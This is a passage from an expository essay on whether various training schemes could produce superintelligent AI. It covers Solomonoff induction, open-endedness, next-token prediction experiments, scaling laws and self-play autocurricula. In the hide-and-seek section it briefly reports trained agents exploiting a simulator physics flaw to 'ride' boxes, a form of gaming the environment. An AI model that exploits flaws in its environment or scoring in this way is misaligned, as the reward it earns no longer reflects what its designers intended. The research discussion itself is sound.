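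The measure itself has the same weakness. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of language gives that policy a score close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the language could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, so they conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to the chosen language.

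Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. Such an agent would sometimes test the threat. But Leike and Hutter point out that thorough exploration can require actions that the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

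"All environments" therefore does not fully specify a task, because somebody has to decide how much each environment counts. The languages in these proofs are artificial, but real developers make a similar choice when they decide how much of each kind of problem to include in training.

### There is always a harder problem

Solomonoff's predictor is simple to describe but impossible to run. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proved that no simple program that can be run could learn to predict everything, even with unlimited time and data.

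Any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence will be wrong every time on some sequence. A second program can generate that sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting the opposite of its prediction. This second program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse the answer.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence it fails to predict would be simple enough to be among those it was supposed to learn. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. The extra complexity has to be information that the predictor can't get from the sequence, however long the sequence runs.

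A short learning program can't learn to predict everything just by running longer, which is evidence against the strongest version of the idea that intelligence has a small common core. A system could still acquire the complexity it needs by training on other data, and a trained network's weights may hold a lot of it.

The result concerns the worst case, though. Legg describes a very simple predictor that can learn sequences of any complexity, as long as they eventually become all zeros. Natural events don't usually follow a pattern designed to contradict a particular predictor, although an opponent who has studied the predictor might create one.

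The time hierarchy theorem, a 1960s result in computer science, establishes something similar for computing time. Some problems with inputs n symbols long can be solved in around n³ steps, but no program can always solve them in a number of steps proportional to n². The proof again uses reversal. The input is the text of a program, and the right answer is the opposite of the output that program would give within the shorter time limit when run on its own text. A program with more time can run the input program and reverse its output. No program that keeps to the shorter limit can solve the problem, because it would give the wrong answer when its input is its own text.

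The same argument applies to longer and longer time limits, so there is no final level of difficulty. But at each level, a plodding program with no other ability can find the answer if it has enough time. The theorem guarantees an endless supply of problems that need more computation, but it doesn't show that they need more intelligence. Adding longer numbers, for example, takes more computation but no more intelligence. An endless scale of difficulty would select for intelligence only if each level required new ideas, or if limits on computing made shortcuts necessary.

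### Training on the outputs of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to get neural networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps to produce at most 256 symbols of output, and trained networks to predict that output one symbol at a time. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 rounds of 128.

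In theory, a network with unlimited capacity that trained perfectly on such data would approach Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on the programs rose. Real networks fall well short, but larger ones did better across several architectures. They also had a lower loss than a baseline that the researchers calculated from the programs that generated the sequences. The networks never saw those programs. The researchers describe this baseline as loose, so beating it doesn't show that the networks were close to ideal.

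The same training also made transformers slightly more accurate on 15 other problems, including arithmetic and reversing strings, with no further training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on simpler random sources for which they could calculate the ideal predictions. The largest transformer matched the ideal predictor on sequences of the usual length, but transformers did poorly on sequences four times as long.

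One reason for the limited transfer may be that random programs rarely do anything people care about. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that random generation could in principle produce a program that plays chess or prints the works of Shakespeare, but the chance is extremely small. Human writing is much closer to the tasks people want done. The researchers proved that a developer can favour more interesting programs without losing universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. In their own programming language, one such change made interesting programs 137 times as common.

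Researchers disagree about how much an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor is worth. Grau-Moya and colleagues think good approximations are possible in principle. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the predictor's optimality properties. An approximation could still be very useful, as Newton's physics is, but the proofs about the ideal predictor would not apply to it.

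*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much extra prediction error can result when a predictor's total loss is a small amount, η bits, above the ideal. Averaged over all environments, with simpler ones given more weight, the extra error is at most proportional to η. But in a single environment of complexity K, it can be as large as about η × 2^K.

Their proof uses openings that are very rare in training. Suppose an opening has a probability of one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A predictor could guess blindly for the million symbols that follow it. That adds at most a million bits of loss when the opening occurs, but only about 0.001 bits on average. Training that stops within 0.001 bits of the ideal might therefore leave a system that is useless for a million steps in an environment that always starts with that opening.

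This is a worst case, and Li and Teng do not claim that real networks usually fail like this. But it shows that a score can cover every possible task and still put almost no pressure on a system to do well at the complex ones. If superintelligence would appear mainly in complex tasks, the average score is a poor guide to it. Li and Teng propose training more on important tasks that are rare in the data. If a new mix makes no task more than C times as common as it was in training, the error under that mix is at most proportional to log C + Cη.

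### Does superhuman AI need open-endedness?

Choosing a better mix once may not be enough, because a system that masters the mix has nothing left to learn from it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) argues that a route to superhuman AI must keep producing new things to learn. The paper calls a system open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable.

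In their definition, a system produces a series of artifacts, such as inventions, proofs or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, artifact T, with expected error ℓ(t, T). The series is novel if, wherever the observer stops learning, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the series makes any later artifact easier to predict, so that ℓ(t′, T) is smaller than ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ is between t and T.

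An observer watching random static on a television can learn how often each shade appears, but after that sees nothing new. If somebody keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. An aircraft designer's work might be open-ended to an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from it, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find nothing new in it.

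Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended because it must find solutions that no human could. They think a fixed collection of human data is unlikely to produce this ability, though they accept that a sufficient collection could exist in principle, since any future superintelligence will have trained on some body of data. But people rarely record the whole process of discovery, including the failed attempts, so developers probably can't gather that data in advance. A system would do better to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do.

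Their examples show that open-endedness and generality are separate properties. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that people could learn from, but it could only play Go. AdA, the agent that learned unfamiliar games in simulated worlds, was more general. Its world had 25 billion possible tasks, but a very large number of tasks only delays the ceiling, and AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, will run out of novelty once its agents can cross every course the program can describe.

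This definition of open-endedness has weaknesses as a guide to superintelligence. A series can be novel forever without becoming much more surprising, since a prediction error that goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 always rises but never reaches 1. Novelty may also be worthless, and Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer's limitations. In the paper's example, a person reading Wikipedia may find it open-ended until their memory is full, although Wikipedia at any one moment is a fixed set of articles.

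It is also doubtful that superintelligence strictly requires open-endedness. A system could stop improving and still be superintelligent, even if a more capable observer could eventually predict everything it did. The argument is more convincing as a claim about training, because it gives a reason to expect progress on any fixed set of tasks to slow.

Hughes and colleagues expected in 2024 that enlarging models and their fixed datasets would soon bring little improvement. Developers have since added a lot of training in which models try things and get feedback. This is consistent with that expectation but does not show that fixed data had reached its limit.

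If humans are the observers, a system by definition stops being open-ended once its products become too complex for people to learn from. Hughes and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of safety and usefulness, and want systems that explain their discoveries as they go. If human approval is the score, the limits of human understanding also put a ceiling on what optimisation can reward. Game outcomes, proof checkers and physical experiments could keep rewarding improvement after people stopped understanding it, but only improvement in what each one measures.

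## Predicting human text

A language model trains on text by predicting each next token, and its score depends on which token actually comes next in the document. Nobody has to judge the predictions, so the limits of human judgement don't directly limit the score. The documents cover nearly everything people write about, which gives the task the variety that chess lacks. Developers have built their broadest systems so far by starting with this task, but researchers disagree about how capable a system it could produce by itself.

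### What the score rewards

For a passage of N tokens, the predictive loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, having seen all the tokens before it.

The table shows how two imaginary predictors might do on the sentence "When the floating ice melted, the water level stayed the same." It covers the part after "the water" and counts each word and the full stop as one token. The first predictor uses only the usual patterns of English sentences. The second also uses the fact that floating ice already displaces its own weight of water, so the level doesn't change when the ice melts.

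| Next token | First predictor | Surprise | Second predictor | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| level | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| stayed | 1/32 | 5 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| the | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| same | almost 1 | about 0 | almost 1 | about 0 |
| full stop | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The first predictor's loss is 9/5, or 1.8 bits per token, and the second's is 1.0. The whole difference comes from one word, on which knowing some physics lowers the loss. Predicting the other tokens depends mostly on knowing grammar and habits of phrasing.

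This score makes many skills easier to learn because it rewards partial progress, like marking twenty-digit addition digit by digit instead of all or nothing. A model that raises the probability of "stayed" from 1/32 to 1/16 improves its score by one bit, even if it still gives "rose" a higher probability. In training, the model also sees the document's real words up to each point, so it can learn to predict the end of a calculation before it can do the beginning.

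Predicting one token at a time can reward thinking ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of predicting the next move in a chess game, which is easier for a model that considers what might happen afterwards. A transformer also reuses the calculations it made at earlier tokens, and training adjusts those calculations to help with later predictions. The model may therefore predict one token slightly less accurately so that it can predict the rest of the passage better.

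### From text to the world

Much of the case for text prediction goes back to *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus. Janus argued that a model trained on human writing could become more capable than the best writer in its data, contrary to a common assumption. The essay put the upper limit at "the conditional structure of the universe" that all the data together imply. Janus meant how some things depend on others, such as what a doctor writes given a patient's symptoms, or what a thermometer shows given the weather.

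Janus called such a model a simulator because it can continue many kinds of situation token by token, much as a physicist can use the laws of motion to predict what happens next from many starting points. The model is distinct from the people it writes as. It can continue a novelist's paragraph and then a beginner's homework without having the abilities or aims of either.

*The limit of language models* builds on this with a three-step argument. Language is a model of reality. For example, "dogs are mammals" appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. GPT-3 predicts text by modelling language. Modelling is transitive, so anything that models language also models the reality that language describes.

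According to the post, predicting text ever more accurately would require some understanding of the processes that produced it. These include people, with their knowledge, aims and mistakes, and the things people measured and recorded in timestamps, log files, databases, records of experiments and scientific papers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described text as a shadow of the processes that caused it.

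On this view, a perfect predictor would learn at least all the knowledge that humans have written down. It could also combine findings that nobody had put together. If one paper reports that a disease depends on a certain enzyme and another reports that a drug blocks that enzyme, the predictor could use both to help predict the result of a trial that neither paper mentions.

The weak step is the assumption that modelling is transitive, so that a program that models text also models the world the text describes. A library catalogue describes books, but a program could learn to predict the next shelf number in the catalogue without learning anything about what the books say. We can conclude that text prediction teaches a fact about the world only if the fact leaves some trace in the text and learning the fact is an efficient way to predict that trace.

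Limited capacity makes the second condition more plausible. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At a loss of about 2.8 bits per token, even a well-compressed copy of that text would take 3.9 trillion bits, but 70 billion 16-bit weights can hold only 1.1 trillion bits. The model could memorise some passages, but it had to find regularities to predict the rest. Facts about the world are among the most widely useful regularities.

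In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compared next-token prediction with how the human brain learns. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. This produces a model of the world that people use for much more than prediction. If the theory is right, we can't infer much about what a system can do from the fact that it learned by prediction. However, the comparison doesn't show that text alone is enough to learn such a model, because a child also has a brain shaped by evolution and can test predictions by acting, for example by pushing a cup off a table.

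### Predicting can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) disputes the idea that training on human text limits a model to human intelligence, mainly by arguing that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A person can write the line "3233, 53, 61" by multiplying 53 by 61, but a predictor that has seen only 3233 has to find its factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. The same problem arises with a list of hashes, which are codes calculated from pieces of text, if each hash is followed by its original text. Calculating a hash is easy, but a good hash function makes it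 practically impossible to recover the text from it.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. Scientists writing a paper report results that their experiment has already produced, while a predictor has to work them out from the description of the method. Journalists can write about events after they happen, but a predictor has to foresee them. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting exactly which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person very well.

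AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument with doctors' notes. A doctor can wait for test results before writing down a diagnosis, but a predictor gets a better score if it works out the diagnosis from the symptoms. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a transcript in which a student interviews a physics professor. The transcript leaves out the thinking the professor does silently before answering, so the predictor has to do some equivalent of it. Yudkowsky's essay was still part of the debate in May 2026, when the LessWrong post *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* linked to it.

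Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay that the task can demand more than human intelligence, but he thought we could infer little from this about what a real system would learn. If the human brain tries to predict its sensory input, its task is equally unlimited. Kulveit had a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, and predicting what appeared on the friend's screen would have required a model of particle collisions. We can't conclude that physicists are superintelligent just because they see signals that only a superintelligence could predict.

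Kulveit argued that the important thing is how a system uses its limited resources. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but we can't infer anything about their abilities from the fact that the task is impossible. When a person makes systematic mistakes, the easiest way to predict them may be to go through the same faulty reasoning. Predicting random mistakes might take so much effort that a system using its resources well would not try. Kulveit also thought it made no sense to compare the difficulty of two tasks without saying how well a system has to do them. People predict their surroundings well enough to live, but they would not match GPT-4 at predicting text.

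Another participant in the discussion pointed out that practically all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, leave room for performance above human level. Yudkowsky replied to his critics that he had meant only to refute the argument that training on human text can't produce abilities that humans lack.

He refutes it, but a case for superintelligence needs more. Calculating pi, like adding ever longer numbers, can go on forever without requiring any other ability. The prime numbers and hashes have the same weakness, because a program that could factor large numbers would predict the list perfectly and might be useless for everything else. The results sections of papers are better evidence for a general incentive because they cover so many subjects. A system that could predict most of them would need to know a lot of science, or be able to work it out.

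How well humans do on this score is also a poor guide to general ability. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people did worse than even fairly small models, which could not reason nearly as well as people. Much of the score evidently depends on knowing precisely how common words are in different contexts, which people have little use for.

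### Rare skills and common habits

Training lowers the average loss over all tokens, so a skill that few tokens require has little effect on that average. For example, a skill that is needed for one token in a billion and saves 10 bits each time lowers the average loss by 0.00000001 bits. A small improvement in matching an author's style might save only 0.01 bits at a time, but on a tenth of all tokens. That would lower the average loss by 0.001 bits, which is 100,000 times as much.

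Over a training run of ten trillion tokens, the rare skill comes up 10,000 times and lowers the total loss by 100,000 bits. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right that networks trade lower loss against the complexity of a solution, a skill that takes a million bits to store may not be worth learning. Averaging gradients over a batch also makes the skill harder to find. A batch of four million tokens has about a one in 250 chance of including it, and when it does, the gradient also reflects everything the network could improve on the other tokens.

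Skills with many uses fare better in this comparison. If one way of reasoning helps with 100,000 kinds of problem, each appearing once in a billion tokens, it helps prediction as much as the improvement in style does. Text prediction should therefore favour broad skills over narrow expertise of equal difficulty. Fixed games lack this incentive for generality. But text prediction favours the reasoning that human documents commonly call for, and skills far beyond human ability may help with very few tokens.

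*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and colleagues, proposes that networks learn many separate skills, beginning with those that lower the loss most. A network may learn each skill suddenly, but there are so many skills that its average loss falls smoothly. If this is right, a tiny improvement in loss late in training could reflect many rare skills.

Some skills are hard to train because partial progress toward them doesn't improve predictions. In the list of primes, the second factor is fairly easy to learn to predict once the first is visible, because it requires only division. The first factor is much harder, because a network that had learned part of a factoring method might predict it no better than one that had learned nothing. The hash list is even harder, since good hash functions are designed so that partial knowledge of how to reverse them doesn't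 help. Scientific results are easier to learn to predict, because someone with a rough understanding of a subject can rule out many outcomes.

Human text can also be hard to predict because it leaves out the thinking that went into it. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph, but a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers before it predicts each token. If an answer depends on a thousand steps that have to happen one after another, and the document leaves them all out, a network with a hundred layers can't carry them out before predicting the answer. It would need a shortcut, even if training strongly rewards predicting the answer correctly.

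### What scaling laws measure

Developers can estimate how much improvement is left. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla. They fitted the models' losses with the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is now the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The formula measures surprise with natural logarithms, so we multiply by 1.44 to get bits.

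The formula gives a loss of about 2.79 bits per token for Chinchilla. Of this, 0.12 bits come from the model's limited size and 0.24 from the limited amount of training text. The other 2.44 bits are the irreducible term, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. Halving the 0.12 bits would take nearly eight times as many weights, and halving the 0.24 bits would take about twelve times as much text.

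The exact size of the irreducible term is uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) and put it at about 2.62 bits per token. By their estimate, a perfect version of Chinchilla would save about 0.23 bits per token, compared with 0.36 under the original formula.

The 0.23 bits left to learn from text could include abilities far beyond any human's, because 0.001 bits is enough for 100,000 of the rare skills described above. A slightly better sense of where commas go could lower the loss by the same amount as the ability to predict experiments.

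The irreducible term may also include text that a more capable model could predict, because researchers estimate the term by extending a curve through models they have already trained. If none of those models made any progress on factoring large numbers, the factors are counted as unpredictable, even though the products determine them completely. The same may be true of some papers' results sections. Scaling laws are good evidence about how much a larger model of the same type will improve its average predictions, but they can't show the upper limit on ability.

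### Three experiments on what prediction teaches

Researchers can test the argument more directly by training a network to predict data from a process they fully understand. *Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues, did this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The paper trained a small transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", without the rules or any description of a board.

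The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when the researchers removed every game with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, from its training data, so it had not simply memorised the games. They also trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for a probe trained on the activity of a network with random weights.

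A probe could find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered its internal activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This result goes further than the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which does not show that an agent uses its world model.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, found that the network works out the board largely from many local rules, each covering a few squares and moves. So the network does model the board, but the way it maintains that model looks less like the rulebook than one might expect. Othello is also an unusually favourable case for learning such a model, because the position affects every token in the data, while most facts about the world affect only a tiny share of human text.

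Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the movements of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

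To find out, the researchers trained the network on a few more examples in which it had to give the force on a planet. A network that had already organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have generalised correctly from these examples. They then ran a computer search for the formula that best matched the network's answers. The resulting formulas made no physical sense and differed between groups of solar systems.

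This shouldn't be very surprising, since Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them with a force. The network was scored on predicting where planets go, which it can do without calculating forces. If the training data had also included tides, falling apples and rockets, a single law might have been a more efficient way to predict all of them. Human text does include descriptions of all of these, as well as Newton's law itself. But the experiment shows that excellent prediction is weak evidence that a system has found the principle a scientist would be looking for.

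The third experiment tested whether a predictor can outperform the people who produced its data. For *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the moves of human chess games from an online site, using only games by players rated up to 1000 for one model and up to 1300 for another. Both models played at about 1500 when the researchers made them choose the move they predicted as most likely nearly every time. A player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000.

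A model that predicts the moves of many players can play better than any of them because the players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A perfect predictor learns these percentages. If it picks moves at random with these probabilities, it plays like an average member of the group. But if it always picks the most likely move, it plays the best move every time, which no player in the data did.

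This result shows that a model can outperform the people it learned from. The advantage is limited, because it works like a vote. If 60% of the players made the same mistake in a position, the model would make it every time. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the data. The improvement also came from changing how the researchers chose moves after training. Predictive loss had rewarded the models for assigning bad moves the same probability with which people played them.

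### What text leaves open

The difference between predicting people and being right matters more as predictors improve. Suppose 70% of writers correctly say that the water level stays the same when floating ice melts, and 30% say that it rises. If nothing else in the text shows which kind of writer this is, the best predictor gives those probabilities, and its average surprise is 0.88 bits. A predictor that put 99% on the truth would have an average surprise of 2.0 bits. The better predictor may have learned the correct physics, but it would still score worse if it gave the wrong answer too little probability.

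*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* develops this into an objection to text prediction as a route to superintelligence. Its example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Even if a model could somehow produce the solution, the most likely continuation would be something else, because the people who wrote its training data had not found the solution. Presenting the prompt as part of a textbook published in 2050 doesn't help much, because a good predictor would infer that someone today wrote it, perhaps in a discussion of how to get better answers from language models.

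The essay even suggests that better prediction could make a model less useful. Children learning English often go through a stage of saying "goed" because they have learned the general rule but not yet the exception. A partly trained model might likewise extend its abilities beyond anything in the data, then lose that capacity as it learned to match human writing more exactly. This is speculation, but Wurgaft and colleagues observed something similar when their networks went from the general method back to memorising.

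According to the essay, training a model on examples of questions and answers does not remove the problem. The model then predicts what a helpful answerer would write, but that answerer doesn't know the solution to alignment either. A user might have to put so much information into the prompt to get a very unlikely answer that they would have nearly worked out the answer themselves.

These are good reasons to doubt that a pure text predictor would show superhuman ability when asked, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would have any. A predictor that could foresee the results of experiments would predict scientific papers better, whatever it wrote when asked about alignment. Further training might then make that ability usable. Part of the disagreement arises because *The limit of language models* is about what a system must know to predict well, while much of the objection is about what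 it would write.

Other gaps limit what a model can know. *The limit of language models* acknowledges that people have never written down much of their practical knowledge, and that a model can't learn about features of the universe that have left no trace in human writing. The text may also be consistent with more than one possible universe. If two theories of physics differ only at energies that no accelerator has reached, choosing the right one wouldn't improve a model's predictions of the text.

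Despite these gaps, the post's author still expects text prediction to lead to superintelligence in the limit. That may be true, since a predictor could be far more capable than any human and still not know which theory is right. But nobody has shown that a real training run could reach the required accuracy. A fixed archive of text also can't select for unlimited ability, in the sense defined earlier, because it contains a finite amount of information.

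The archive is also finite in practice. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would probably train on all of it between 2026 and 2032. The Chinchilla formula predicts that going from 1.4 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by less than 0.2 bits. Images, sound and video can supply more data, including much that people never put into words. One commenter on *The limit of language models* suggested predicting the raw signal from a camera and microphone. That would supply some of what text leaves out, but a system that only observes can't choose which experiment to run.

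A text predictor also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because in training it always continues words that somebody else wrote, while in use it continues its own. Yann LeCun has long argued that errors will therefore build up. If each token has a 0.1% chance of making an answer irrecoverably wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of avoiding this. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had seen something like this when ChatGPT played chess. It would wrongly state that a queen had been captured and then treat the mistake as fact. Others replied that people often make mistakes too, but go back and correct them. Current models can often do the same, and they work through much longer tasks than LeCun's calculation would suggest, but their training has included more than text prediction.

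Developers now follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and a program or person scores the results. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, points out that text prediction makes a token more likely because it appeared in an existing document, while reinforcement learning makes a token more likely because it was part of an attempt that earned a high reward. That attempt can be something no human has ever written, and the model is no longer penalized for being right where most writers are wrong.

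## Competition against other learners

Unlike a text archive, an opponent that is also learning changes as a model improves. When one side in a contest improves, the other side's old methods stop working, so it has to find better ones. These make the contest harder for the first side, without anyone having to design a harder task.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire version of Go. A lone player places black stones on an empty 19 × 19 board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player takes alternate turns placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

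Learners that compete set each other new challenges as they adapt. "Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" (Leibo et al., 2019) calls such a series of challenges an autocurriculum. The paper looks for a way around what it calls the "problem problem". If a learner's environment limits its cleverness, developers who want cleverer systems have to keep building richer environments by hand, which is very laborious.

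An autocurriculum can also help with reachability. A learner at a local optimum normally stays there because small changes to its strategy lower its score. But once an opponent learns to counter that strategy, it scores badly, and some of the same changes may now raise the score.

Opponents of similar strength give the clearest signal. In the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. Gaining ten points raises the expected score against an equal from 50% to 51.4%, but against someone 800 points weaker only from 99.01% to 99.06%. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that training against a much weaker opponent therefore gives gradient descent almost no signal. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always about as good as the learner.

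### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world to test how far an autocurriculum could go. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

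The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of the game, and nobody scored during that time. After that, the hiders got +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. The agents got no reward for using the boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early games | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
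| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

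The researchers had expected the locking of the ramps to be the last stage, but competition then led agents to ride boxes. This trick works only because the simulator lets agents push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding, so it would be useless under ordinary physics.

The score could not show whether the agents were becoming more capable, because one team's gain is the other's loss. Baker and colleagues therefore trained the agents on five other tasks with the same objects and controls. They compared these agents with some that started from scratch and others that had first been trained with a reward for reaching rarely visited situations.

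The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and putting boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved behind a wall. In the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than the agents that started from scratch and reached the same performance, although they had already built shelters in hundreds of millions of games.

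Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving their surroundings, but that their skills were too tied to hide-and-seek to carry over. Transfer was weak even though the tasks were set in the same simulated world. The competition rewarded a long series of new skills, but it did not reward learning them in a form that would work elsewhere. Variety in the environment also mattered, since fewer of the six stages appeared when the researchers randomised it less.

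### When beating an opponent is not progress

Competition can also lead learners to cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, one player learns to beat rock with paper, the opponent switches to scissors, and the first player goes back to rock. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

Balduzzi and colleagues consider games in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that any such game is the sum of two parts. The first is a ladder, on which every player v has a rating f(v) and the result against w is f(v) − f(w). The second, which most games have to some degree, is cyclic. Each player's results in this part average zero over all opponents, so a win against one has to come with losses to others.

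Suppose a game has four strategies. In the table, 1 means that the row strategy beats the column strategy, and −1 means that it loses.

| | Rush | Defend | Expand | Master | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Defend | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Expand | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Master | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |

The averages are the ratings, so the ladder predicts that Master beats each of the others by 3/4 − (−1/4) = 1 and that the other three draw with one another. Subtracting these predictions from the table leaves rock-paper-scissors between Rush, Defend and Expand.

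A learner that starts with Rush and trains against its latest version has to find a strategy that beats Rush. Master also beats Rush but may be much harder to find than Defend, so the learner goes from Rush to Defend, then to Expand, then back to Rush. It has beaten its previous version every time, yet its rating is still −1/4. If it had to beat all three earlier versions, only Master would be good enough.

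This is why developers who use self-play usually keep a varied collection of old versions as opponents. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) works out how large the collection must be in a simplified case, where strategies fall into layers and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below, so cycles occur only within a layer. A learner that always finds a strategy that beats its whole collection keeps climbing if the collection has at least as many strategies as the largest layer it still has to get through.

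The layers can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next. In their proof, each player first encodes a number in the order it places stones on its own half of the board. Both players then use a shared table to look up which of them should win, and the other deliberately loses. The table can be filled in any way, so the wins can be arranged in a cycle.

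Czarnecki and colleagues think that strategies that beat one another in a cycle are most common at middling levels of skill and become rarer towards the top and the bottom, which gives a game the shape of a spinning top. They found this shape when they sampled about 1,000 playing programs for each of several games, including noughts and crosses and a tiny version of Go. A simulated learner kept cycling between strategies when it faced a small collection of opponents, but above a critical size it reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

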